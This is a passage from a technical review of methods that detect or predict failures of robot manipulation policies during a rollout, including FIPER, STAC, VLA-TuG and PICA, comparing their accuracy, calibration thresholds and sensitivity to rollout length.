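The novelty score is the random network distillation error on the policy's embeddings. Römer and colleagues also tried computing it on raw images, which worked much worse. They argue that the part of the policy that produces the embeddings learns to drop details that don't matter for the task, such as visual noise.

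The uncertainty score, action-chunk entropy, uses the fact that many policies plan several actions at once and include some randomness. At each decision, the policy generates between 30 and 256 plans from the same observation. For each future step, FIPER divides space into cells and counts the share of plans, p_c, that put the gripper in cell c. The entropy for that step is

E = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

and the score is the sum over all steps in the plan. If every plan puts the gripper in the same cell, E is 0. If half of the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, with each half in a single cell, E is 1.

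Entropy handles such choices better than variance does. Suppose the plans form two tight clusters 10 centimeters apart. Their variance is 25 square centimeters, compared with about 8 if they are spread evenly over the same 10 centimeters. Yet the clusters represent a clear choice between two routes, while the even spread suggests that the policy has no clear plan. With cells 1 centimeter wide, entropy is higher for the even spread, as it should be, at 3.3 compared with 1 for the clusters. The measure can still fail if the demonstrations themselves vary a lot, because successful rollouts then also have high entropy and raise the threshold.

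FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps, so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. Römer and colleagues compared this with adding up all scores since the start of the rollout. The running total raised alarms much later, and they concluded that it detects failed rollouts mainly because those rollouts last longer. However, the windows they chose for FIPER were 25 and 50 decisions long, and rollouts in their chair-pushing task last at most 22 decisions, so in that task FIPER also uses a running total. A later re-evaluation of FIPER examined how much elapsed time contributes to its accuracy.

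### Results on five tasks

Römer and colleagues trained and calibrated the detectors with 50 successful rollouts for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. The table gives balanced accuracy. The clustering method measures the distance from the current embedding to the nearest of 64 typical embeddings. STAC measures disagreement between successive plans.

| Task | Clustering | logpZO | STAC | Novelty alone | Entropy alone | FIPER |
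|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
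| Average | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

FIPER had the best average, and most of its lead over the novelty score alone came from raising fewer false alarms. The novelty score caught 89% of failures but also flagged 55% of successes, while FIPER caught 92% and flagged 35%. The clustering method did worst, flagging 76% of successes.

In the three simulated tasks, though, adding FIPER's novelty score improved on entropy alone by at most 0.01. The novelty score helped more in the two real tasks, but these had only 20 test rollouts each. The evidence that a policy's uncertainty predicts failure is therefore stronger than the evidence that novelty improves the prediction.

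Römer and colleagues also varied the type of threshold and the rule for combining the scores. The last column gives the average alarm time in detected failures, as a share of the maximum rollout length.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| both scores are high | constant conformal | 59% | 13% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
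| both scores are high | step by step | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| either score is high | conformal band | 98% | 82% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| either score is high | constant conformal | 93% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| either score is high | step by step | 100% | 95% | 0.53 | 0.02 |

FIPER's main results use the step-by-step threshold, which gives earlier alarms. This threshold is set separately at each step from the mean and standard deviation of the calibration scores. As with Mahato and Ren's alarm on OpenVLA, a rollout has many chances to exceed the threshold, and there is no guarantee about false alarms. The target false-alarm rates ranged from 1% to 10%, but the actual rate was 35%. The conformal band, which does have a guarantee for familiar successes, gave the same balanced accuracy, but its average alarm came about halfway through the maximum time.

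Even the band's false-alarm rate exceeded the targets, probably because most test rollouts had altered conditions and because Römer and colleagues calibrated the novelty score on the same rollouts they used to train it.

### Unfamiliar successes and familiar failures

A detector that tracks failure should give a higher score to a failure in a familiar setting than to a success in an unfamiliar one. A detector that tracks novelty should do the opposite. Römer and colleagues checked this by sorting the simulated rollouts into four groups, according to their outcome and whether the researchers had altered the setup, for example by changing the size of the blocks. They hoped for the following order of scores:

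familiar success ≤ unfamiliar success < familiar failure ≤ unfamiliar failure

On average, both of FIPER's scores were clearly higher for familiar failures than for unfamiliar successes. The gap was larger for its novelty score than for clustering or logpZO, and larger for its entropy score than for STAC.

A novelty score can pass this test because "familiar" describes only the initial setup. If the robot drops a block, the scene soon stops resembling any successful rollout, so the novelty score rises even though nobody altered the setup. The averages probably also include many steps after the mistake, when a warning is of little use. The test shows that the scores respond to more than the altered setup, but not that they predict failures in scenes that still look normal.

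The policy's published success rates were 89% in familiar rollouts and 57% in altered ones for sorting, 60% and 36% for stacking, and 40% and 29% for pushing the T-shaped block. A detector that flagged every rollout with an altered setup, and no others, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.63, 0.59 and 0.56 on these tasks. FIPER's novelty score reached 0.59, 0.70 and 0.55. It clearly beat this hypothetical detector only in stacking, presumably because it also flagged states that the policy reached through its own mistakes.

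### STAC and the policy that is consistently wrong

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. STAC relies on the observation that a failing policy often keeps changing its plan, so it doesn't need to measure novelty. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, executes 8 and then plans again. The last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may hit it.

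Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading, because a policy that can go either way may pick a different side each time by chance. STAC therefore samples many plans at each decision and measures the distance D between the two sets over the steps where they overlap. The score is the running total:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j

The alarm threshold is a high percentile of the final totals in successful rollouts. In the simulated box-closing task, STAC caught 99% of failures and flagged 6% of all successes and 7% of the unfamiliar ones. Embedding-based detectors flagged every unfamiliar success in the same task.

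STAC misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong. A robot may place an object in the wrong spot or stand still because the policy keeps producing the same output. Successive plans then agree, so the score stays low. On two tasks altered to produce mostly this kind of failure, STAC's hit rate was 44%.

Agia and colleagues therefore run STAC alongside a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that can answer questions about images. The vision-language model receives video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. It needed video, because when given only a single image in the box-closing task, it flagged every rollout.

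The combined system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either monitor does. It caught 93% of failures on the two difficult tasks, and its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures, the vision-language model caught 9, and Sentinel caught all 10 but raised one false alarm in 10 successes.

The extra alarms tend to come late. The vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to respond. In the box-closing task, it raised its alarms after about 21 seconds, while STAC took about 7 seconds in familiar conditions and 15 in unfamiliar ones. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and doesn't aim to predict them.

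STAC also did much worse in Römer and colleagues' tests, catching only 9% of failures in sorting and 35% in stacking. They explain that its score jumps when a policy commits to one of several good options. For example, half of the plans might go left and half right before the choice, and all of them left afterwards, so the two sets differ even though nothing is wrong. This happens in successful rollouts too, which raises the threshold for flagging a failure.

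The two groups also got different results for pushing the T-shaped block, although Römer and colleagues reused Agia and colleagues' recorded rollouts. STAC's balanced accuracy was above 0.90 in the original study and 0.71 in the later one. The main known difference is that Agia and colleagues summed the score over the whole rollout, while Römer and colleagues used a window of 15 decisions. Some of STAC's original accuracy may therefore come from the length of failed rollouts.

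### VLA-FAIL: an alarm if either score is high

Sampling dozens of plans at every decision is too slow for a large VLA. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores that add at most about 2% to the policy's planning time.

Seligmann and colleagues' novelty score is a Mahalanobis distance on the policy's last-layer features. The policy has one feature vector for each planned action, and the score is the largest of their distances. The means and covariances come from the data used to fine-tune the policy. In a kitchen task, using separate statistics for each position in the plan raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 1.00 for X-VLA, one of the two policies they tested. This area combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are correct, over all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. The policies generate actions from random noise, which also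 changes the features, so the researchers feed in the same noise every time they compute the score.

The other score is similar to STAC but takes less compute. It compares a single old plan with a single new one and divides the mismatch by the amount of movement in the plan, so a mismatch of 1 centimeter counts ten times as much when the gripper is moving 2 centimeters as when it is moving 20. The score is then averaged over time, since one change of plan is often harmless.

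The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six real tasks and over the four task groups of LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered conditions. π0.5 is a larger VLA than X-VLA. Scores can't be compared across columns, because the measure depends on how often the policy fails.

| Detector | X-VLA, real | π0.5, real | X-VLA, simulated | π0.5, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
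| Novelty alone | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Plan consistency alone | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Alarm if either is high | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Plan consistency alone did at least as well as the combination in every column. Seligmann and colleagues still prefer the combination because it was among the three best detectors on nearly all tasks and the novelty score often gives an earlier warning. With X-VLA in simulation, a measure that penalizes late and missed alarms was 0.27 for plan consistency alone and 0.18 for the combination. With π0.5, the two scores were nearly the same.

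They also replaced the Mahalanobis distance with random network distillation and with logpZO, using the same features. Neither was better on average at giving early and correct alarms, and both took more than twice as long to prepare. The simple Mahalanobis formula seems to be good enough once the features are well chosen.

VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that stops for no reason or ignores its instruction, because both the features and the plans may look normal. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases, as Sentinel does.

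### FIDeL: filtering out harmless anomalies

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, use a vision-language model to cancel alarms rather than raise them. Their system, FIDeL, looks for anything unusual in the camera image, then decides whether it threatens the task.

FIDeL divides each image into patches and stores the mean and spread of each patch's features at every step of the expert demonstrations. During a rollout, it calculates how much the current patches would have to change to match those stored for each step, and uses the smallest result as the anomaly score. Because the current image can match any step, FIDeL doesn't treat a rollout as anomalous merely for being slow. But it also can't detect actions in the wrong order, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong sequence.

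If enough patches exceed their thresholds, the vision-language model receives the current image, the matching expert image, a description of the task and a map of the unusual regions. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless, such as someone walking past in the background, or as a failure, such as a spilled cup.

Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on a soldering task that a learned policy performed and on ten tasks in which a person controlled the arm remotely. All their figures are for single images, not whole rollouts. FIDeL's anomaly score alone had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 for soldering, compared with 0.83 for logpZO and 0.54 for STAC. On the ten remote-controlled tasks, the anomaly score had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for logpZO.

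In these figures, every anomaly counts as something to detect. When Rolland and colleagues counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal soldering images without an alarm fell by 23 percentage points. The filter recovered much of this loss but made FIDeL miss a few real failures. The full system caught 85.8% of failure images and raised no alarm on 74.8% of the others.

FIDeL has no access to the policy, so it can't determine which unusual situations that policy can handle. The vision-language model can recognize that a spilled cup is a problem for any policy, but it has more difficulty with an unusual lamp that disrupts one policy but not another.

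### What the extra signal is for

Some of these combinations, including those in FIPER and FIDeL, let a second check veto an alarm because novelty alone raises too many false ones. In FIPER's table of alarm rules, letting either score trigger an alarm led to false alarms in 57% to 95% of successful runs.

VLA-FAIL and Sentinel use the extra signal to catch more failures. At fixed thresholds, adding it can increase false alarms but can't reduce them. VLA-FAIL needs the signal because a policy can fail in states that don't look new. Sentinel, which has no novelty score, needs it because consistent plans can still be wrong. All four systems measure some aspect of the policy's behavior or the task's progress, because unfamiliarity did not provide enough information.

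A newer method takes its signal from the way the policy generates an action. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EQC*, train a policy that starts with a random action and improves it in small steps that raise a learned score, called the energy. Training also determines how much the energy should still rise from each point on the way to the final action. At each of the K steps, the detector compares the actual remaining rise with this expected value, and the alarm score is the average gap:

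U = (1/K) Σ |actual remaining rise − expected remaining rise|

The actual rise is divided by the squared distance between the first and the final action, so that large movements don't automatically score higher.

On simulated tasks with and without altered conditions, the ROC-AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.89 for Diff-DAgger's error measure on the same policy. These figures pool eight conditions whose success rates range from 94% in the original setup to 39% when the robot starts in a different position. If each condition contributed equally, a detector that only recognized the condition would score about 0.73.

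The alarms also helped the policy learn. In a real block-stacking task, an expert took over after each alarm, and the policy then trained on 30 of these recoveries. Its success rate rose from 0% to 96.7%. The same policy reached 58.3% with the same amount of data when a skilled person decided when to take over.

### Where failure data still enter

These detectors learn without failures, but researchers often use failures to choose their settings. Römer and colleagues picked each method's window length and threshold type by its results on the test rollouts, about half of which were failures. FIPER had two windows to adjust and the other methods had one, which may have given it a small advantage. Zhang, Lei and colleagues set their alarm threshold on a tenth of the pooled rollouts, and that tenth seems to have included failures. A user with no failure data would have to guess these settings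 or copy them from another task.

These studies include fewer direct comparisons with failure predictors. Römer and colleagues tested a clustering method from *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), which paired it with a classifier trained on failures. Like Xu and colleagues, they used only the clustering because their setting allows no failure data. Seligmann and colleagues consider SAFE unsuitable for unknown kinds of failure.

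The comparison of FIPER with ReAP and SAFE by Liu, Qing and colleagues is more informative. FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy on seen tasks but the lowest on unseen ones. One likely reason is that Römer and colleagues designed FIPER for policies that perform a single task, and in a new task even a successful rollout may look unfamiliar. OpenVLA also outputs only one action at a time, so the entropy score covers only a single step.

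## VLA-TuG: predicting failures before they begin on unfamiliar tasks

SAFE and FIPER both lost accuracy on unseen tasks, although only SAFE learns from failures. Part of SAFE's difficulty may come from training on the steps after the decisive mistake, such as those after a cup has fallen to the floor. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (November 2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues suggest that such steps teach a predictor to recognize a failure that has already happened rather than foresee one. Their predictor, VLA-TuG, learns only from the steps up to the failure onset.

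### Four ways to label a failed rollout

Podolinsky and colleagues compare four sets of labels. Suppose a rollout lasts 100 steps and the robot drops a cup at step 60. With a window of six steps, or 2.4 seconds in their main simulation, the labels are:

| Labels | Steps marked "failure" | Steps marked "normal" | Steps left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 1–60 | none | 61–100 |
| Onset window | 54–60 | 1–53 | 61–100 |
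| Post-onset | 54–100 | 1–53 | none |
| Whole rollout | 1–100 | none | none |

All steps of successful rollouts count as normal in every version. VLA-TuG uses the pre-onset labels and SAFE uses the whole-rollout labels.

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) treats a failure label at step 1 as noise if the robot has done nothing wrong yet. It uses hand-marked onsets, the steps where failures begin, to train its detector to score low before the onset and high after it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection but needs no hand-marked onsets. It takes the onset to be the step where the detector's score jumps the most, and trains the detector to give a higher average score after that step than before it.

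Much of this disagreement is about what the score should measure. Ma and colleagues want to know whether the robot is failing now, which it isn't at step 1, while VLA-TuG's score is meant to show whether it will fail. Like SAFE-LSTM's labels, pre-onset labels push the score in an early state towards the share of rollouts that fail from there, apart from a correction for unequal numbers of failure and normal steps. Labelling the same state normal pushes the score towards 0, so the detector isn't trained to warn until the mistake is under way.

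With pre-onset labels, the score may reflect how hard a task is instead of signs of a coming mistake, as with SAFE-MLP's alarms at the first step.

### The probe and its failure modes

VLA-TuG reads the activations of one layer of the policy, which is either π0.5 or GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. It averages them separately over the main camera image, the wrist camera image and the instruction, and joins the three averages into one embedding of 6,144 numbers, which goes into a recurrent network like SAFE-LSTM's. Three small networks then use its memory:

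- One outputs the failure score, between 0 and 1.
- One outputs a probability for each of ten failure modes, such as a failed grasp, the wrong object or no progress.
- One learns to match a short text description of what the robot is doing, such as "reaching for mug". It serves only as an extra training signal.

Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, generated the onsets, failure modes and descriptions from the videos, at a cost of about one cent per failed rollout. Some of these onsets are probably wrong, so Podolinsky and colleagues moved every onset one or two seconds later and recomputed the results. VLA-TuG kept its rank on the main benchmark.

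Predicting the failure mode could help a robot choose a response, since a failed grasp and a wrong object need different corrections, but the predictions are only moderately accurate. For kinds of task absent from training, the top prediction at the first alarm was right 20% of the time, averaged over seven classes of failure, compared with 14% for guessing. The three most likely classes included the right one 56% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing. If VLA-TuG predicted the mode at the failure's true onset, which a robot can't know, the top prediction would be right 30% of the time. The type of failure is apparently harder to predict when the alarm comes early.

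### New tasks, new combinations and new skills

The main benchmark, LIBERO-X, has 218 simulated tasks, and GR00T failed 1,258 of 2,180 rollouts on them. Podolinsky and colleagues held out tasks in three ways, intended to be increasingly far from the training tasks:

- **New task:** they held out 43 tasks, but similar tasks could remain in training.
- **New combination:** they held out 56 tasks whose combination of skill, type of object, location and length did not occur in training.
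- **New skill:** they held out every task that used one of eight skills, such as pushing a button, and repeated this for each skill.

Their measure is based on the early hit rate, the share of failed rollouts with an alarm at or before the onset. They plot this rate against the false-alarm rate and average it over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, because a detector with more false alarms would be impractical. A perfect detector scores 100. If the early hit rate only equals the false-alarm rate, the score is 20, the average of the numbers from 0 to 40. A detector can score below 20 if its alarms tend to come late, because an alarm at any time in a successful rollout counts as a false alarm, while an alarm in a failed rollout counts as a hit only if it comes by the onset.

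The table gives the scores on unseen tasks and, for comparison, on seen skills. In some of the LIBERO-10 rollouts, an object blocks the camera's view.

| Method | Seen skills | New skill | New combination | New task | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 39.0 | 47.0 | 40.2 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 25.8 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 62.5 | 30.1 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 34.9 | 51.2 | 25.1 |
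| SAFE-MLP | 56.8 | 23.5 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 39.9 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2 | 15.9 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 40.2 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| STAC (plan consistency) | 24.6 | 21.5 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 36.4 | 17.5 | – |

On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG had its largest lead on new skills, where it scored 8.9 points higher than SAFE-LSTM. On new combinations, it led SAFE-MLP by only 0.8 points. A SAFE predictor did better on new tasks, and also on LIBERO-10 with GR00T. VLA-TuG scored higher on new combinations than on new tasks, so the three ways of holding out tasks aren't neatly ordered by difficulty.

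The Mahalanobis distance's score fell from 71.2 to 15.9, which shows that distances to recorded examples can become useless on a new skill. But the distance methods in this study also used failed rollouts, as they did in Gu and colleagues' tests of SAFE, so the result doesn't show how a novelty detector trained only on successes would have done. STAC is the only method in the table that doesn't learn from failures, and it isn't a novelty detector.

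On the real robot, VLA-TuG and SAFE-LSTM both scored close to 20, and SAFE-LSTM did better than VLA-TuG when the onsets were moved one second later. There were only eight tasks, and each run held out one. The held-out task was new to the predictor but not to the policy, which had trained on demonstrations of all eight. Each run also had only 12 to 14 successes for setting the threshold, so these scores are noisy.

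The scores may also be low because a predictor tested on a single task gains nothing from knowing which tasks are hard. That knowledge could help a lot in the simulated tests, where the unseen tasks have different failure rates and an alarm at the first step counts as an early hit. Podolinsky and colleagues did not compare VLA-TuG with a predictor that judges only how hard a task is, so it is unclear how much of the 39.0 on new skills comes from detecting signs of a coming mistake.

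### How much the labels matter

A better test of the labels is to train the same probe with each version. The scores are again for unseen tasks:

| Labels | New skill | New combination | New task | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 39.0 | 47.0 | 40.2 | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Onset window | 25.5 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 45.4 | 39.5 |
| Post-onset | 17.0 | 25.0 | 31.3 | 50.2 | 41.8 |
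| Whole rollout | 21.6 | 31.3 | 38.4 | 52.0 | 43.8 |

Pre-onset labels clearly worked best on new skills and new combinations. This supports the idea that training on steps after the onset teaches the probe to recognize failures that have already happened. Whole-rollout labels scored slightly higher on LIBERO-10 with π0.5, but those results varied a lot between runs.

Cutting off each failed rollout where the failure begins also makes it harder for the probe to predict failure from rollout length, which could explain some of the improvement.

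The labels don't explain every difference between the systems. With whole-rollout labels, SAFE-LSTM scored 30.1 on new skills and VLA-TuG's own probe scored only 21.6, so some of VLA-TuG's other design choices may hurt it. Its outputs for failure modes and text descriptions did not consistently help detection. Without them, it scored 43.6 on new skills, although the difference from the full system is smaller than the variation between skills.

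FailureSpot, which trains its detector to keep its output low until a failure begins, scored 19.6 on new skills in Podolinsky and colleagues' reimplementation. In Ma and colleagues' own tests with the policy π0, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.905 over single steps of unseen tasks, compared with 0.766 for SAFE-MLP. The results are compatible because a detector whose output rises only after a failure begins can do very well on Ma and colleagues' measure and still give no early warning.

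### A threshold with two targets

VLA-TuG's threshold has to meet a target for early hits as well as limit false alarms, whereas a conformal threshold limits only false alarms. The method comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. Each test starts from the assumption that a candidate threshold violates at least one target. The threshold passes only if the calibration rollouts would be very surprising under that assumption.

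Suppose the limit on false alarms is 15% and a threshold flags 3 of 80 successful calibration rollouts. If the true false-alarm rate were 15%, the probability of 3 or fewer alarms would be 0.13%. Podolinsky and colleagues require this probability to be at most 0.25%, so the threshold passes. If the threshold flagged 4 rollouts, the probability would be 0.47% and the threshold would fail. The same kind of test on failed calibration rollouts checks the early hit rate.

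The limit is 0.25% because the search begins at 40 different thresholds and divides a total error probability of 10% among them. With this limit, there is at least a 90% chance that every threshold that passes meets both targets, provided that new rollouts are exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. VLA-TuG uses the passing threshold with the highest early hit rate. If none passes, the method returns no threshold, so the user learns before deployment that the predictor can't support the requested rates.

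This happened often. The table covers 14 runs on LIBERO-X. It pairs each limit on false alarms with the highest early-hit target that passed in at least half of the runs. The last two columns count only the runs with a threshold.

| Limit on false alarms | Target for early hits | Runs with a threshold | False-alarm limit held on unseen tasks | Early-hit target held on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
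| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

On seen tasks, both targets held in every run that had a threshold. Neither target is guaranteed on unseen tasks, but the false-alarm limit still held in 40% to 86% of those runs. With a constant conformal threshold or SAFE's changing band, false alarms stayed within the same limits in at most 29% of runs. These percentages are rough because many of the runs share the same unseen tasks.

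Most of this robustness seems to come from a wide safety margin. With a limit of 20%, the jointly calibrated thresholds had an average false-alarm rate of 10.4% on seen tasks and 15.5% on unseen ones. A constant conformal threshold with a limit of 10% had almost the same rates, 9.3% and 15.6%. A user could therefore get similar protection against false alarms by setting a lower limit for a constant conformal threshold. However, only the joint method also guarantees early hits and can be used to detect that the predictor isn't good enough.

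### How likely an alarm is to be real

With both targets in place, we can also calculate how far to trust an alarm. Let π be the share of rollouts that fail, β the guaranteed early hit rate and α the limit on the false-alarm rate. Then

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Suppose 30% of rollouts fail, the early hit rate is at least 50%, and the false-alarm rate is at most 15%. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 300 fail, and at least 150 of those trigger an early alarm. Of the 700 that succeed, at most 105 trigger an alarm. The chance that a rollout with an alarm ends in failure is therefore at least 150/255, or about 59%. This includes failures where the alarm comes after the onset.

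The bound depends heavily on how often the policy fails. It drops to 15% with the same two rates and a policy that fails only 5% of the time. In the LIBERO-X runs, it ranged from 58% to 71%, which is less impressive than it sounds because about 58% of the rollouts failed. When both targets are 15%, the bound equals the failure rate, so it gives the user no new information. The actual alarms were better than the bound, and at that setting 86% of them were correct on unseen tasks.

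On unseen tasks, the bound held in 70% to 100% of the runs that had a threshold. Most of the exceptions occurred because the failure rate on the new tasks differed from the rate in the calibration rollouts. A user who moves a robot to new tasks would need to estimate the failure rate on those tasks.

### When the robot stops too soon to learn from

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) did the opposite in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They trained their monitor on frames after the failure's onset and left out the earlier frames of failed rollouts, because the policy may still have been behaving normally then.

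VLA-TuG, like the work of Rogers and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder to break the policy's activations into features. It names a feature only if a predefined description, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and it checks the names on new rollouts. The monitor tracks whether each named feature is active, how active it has been recently and how often it switches on and off. It then computes a weighted sum of these measurements, so a user can see which features contributed to an alarm. In one failure, the feature for closing the gripper was active but no feature for a grasp became active.

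In simulation, with π0.5 on four tasks, the monitor had a ROC-AUC of 0.991 and caught 99% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, so the monitor was mostly detecting failures in progress. On a physical robot running the same type of policy, the ROC-AUC was 0.70 for placing a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out chance. The best of the alternative monitors that Ahmed and colleagues specified in advance reached 0.84 and 0.70 on the same two tasks.

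Ahmed and colleagues attribute the gap to the recordings. An operator stopped the physical robot about two seconds after a failure began, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in its failed attempts came after the onset. In simulated rollouts of OpenVLA, which continued to the time limit, the share was 64% to 66%. The small number of physical attempts, 19 for the stove and 22 for the cups, seems a less likely cause. When they reduced the OpenVLA data to similar numbers of rollouts, the median ROC-AUC was still between 0.86 and 1.00.

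This explanation is plausible, but a physical robot differs from a simulator in many other ways, so cutting the simulated failures off two seconds after the onset would have been a more direct test. Still, the result suggests a practical problem for monitors that learn from what happens after a failure begins, because a careful operator will prevent most of it. Pre-onset labels avoid this problem because they use only what happens before anyone needs to step in.

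Ahmed and colleagues' method was also better at detecting failures than at identifying their type. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the record of active features. The diagnosis was correct about the type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and in 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could check.

### What the robot can do after an alarm

Podolinsky and colleagues show how VLA-TuG's alarms could trigger corrections. The robot pauses and makes a small movement chosen for the predicted failure mode, and then the policy resumes. In simulation, the gripper moves a little towards the destination if the predicted failure is a wrong target or a bad placement, and sideways if it is a failed grasp. For any other mode, the policy plans again.

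In one simulated example, the policy was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer, and a nudge to the left led to success. Podolinsky and colleagues only demonstrated the corrections and did not measure how often they work or how often they spoil an attempt that would have succeeded.

*PICA* (Sun, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how alarms affect task success. The system leaves the π0.5 policy unchanged and trains a small monitor to decide when to call GPT-6 Astra, a much larger and slower general-purpose model from OpenAI. The monitor computes its scores from the policy's internal features, its planned actions and the robot's recent movement. It calls GPT-6 Astra when at least four of the last five scores exceed a threshold.

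When called, Astra can return control immediately if nothing seems wrong, guide the arm to a position recorded in an earlier success on the same task, or use the camera images to correct the movement.

| Who controls the robot | Success, simulation | Success, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 95.5% | 21 of 30 |
| Astra alone | 37.5% | 26 of 30 |
| Astra checks every plan | 95.0% | not tested |
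| π0.5, with Astra on call | 99.0% | 28 of 30 |

The simulated figures cover four groups of LIBERO tasks. Most of the improvement came from LIBERO-10, where success rose from 86% to 98%. On the real robot, Astra controlled only 13.6% of the actions. In simulation, calling Astra selectively used about 11,000 tokens (the units of text and image data such models process) per attempt, compared with 938,000 when Astra checked every plan.

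Like SAFE, the monitor is trained on labels for whole rollouts, but each rollout has the same total weight regardless of its length. In a test on 800 new simulated rollouts, it caught 20 of 21 failures and flagged 4.5% of successes. Only 36% of its alarms were correct, because π0.5 rarely failed. False alarms are less of a problem for PICA than for a robot that calls a person, since Astra can return control immediately.

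These results don't show that the monitor would work on unfamiliar tasks, because it trained on rollouts of all 40 simulated tasks and the recorded positions for recovery come from the same task. Some of the improvement may also have come from a timeout that calls Astra once the policy has used up its allotted steps. Sun and colleagues did not test the timeout alone.

Another monitor learned from scratch while the robot worked, without any recorded failures. When Astra intervenes, as when a human takes over, it is impossible to observe whether the policy would have failed. Training therefore rewards the monitor for calling Astra if Astra then makes a physical correction, and penalizes the call if Astra returns control without one and the policy goes on to succeed. This is a reasonable substitute for the missing outcome, but Astra may sometimes correct a movement that would have worked.

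Across 200 attempts at the LIBERO-10 tasks, the success rate rose from 90% in the first 20 to 98% in the last 50. The monitor called Astra 44 times, and the timeout called it another 28 times. On a fixed set of recorded rollouts, the monitor's hit rate rose from 10% to 97%, with a final false-alarm rate of 7%, but that set contained only 10 failures. In a larger test with 110 failures, monitors trained on recordings of such attempts caught 83% of the failures on average.

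## EgoOddball: how much of the score elapsed time explains

A detector that only counts steps can look accurate when successful rollouts stop early and failed ones run to the time limit, as Gu and colleagues noted when they tested SAFE. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this evaluation flaw could have affected published results.

Li and colleagues' main tool is a clock, a detector whose score is the number of steps so far. It has no access to the camera, the robot's joints or the policy. They use the same calibration and alarm rules for the clock as for a real detector, so that the comparison is fair.

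### The most that rollout length can explain

A clock that raises its alarm after step τ flags every rollout longer than τ and no others. Write F_S(τ) for the share of successful rollouts that have ended by step τ, and F_F(τ) for the share of failed ones. The hit rate is 1 − F_F(τ), and the share of successes without an alarm is F_S(τ). Averaging the two gives

balanced accuracy = ½ [1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)]

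The length-only ceiling is this formula's value at the best τ. Suppose 90% of successes end by step 30 and every failure runs to step 48. An alarm just after step 30 catches every failure and flags 10% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. If the remaining successes also end before step 48, a later alarm would score higher.

Researchers can calculate the ceiling from rollout lengths and outcomes alone. A real clock usually scores lower because its threshold has to come from calibration rollouts, not the test rollouts. When the ceiling is high, a detector's high balanced accuracy isn't enough to rule out that it relies on time, but this doesn't prove that it does.

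### FIPER against the clock

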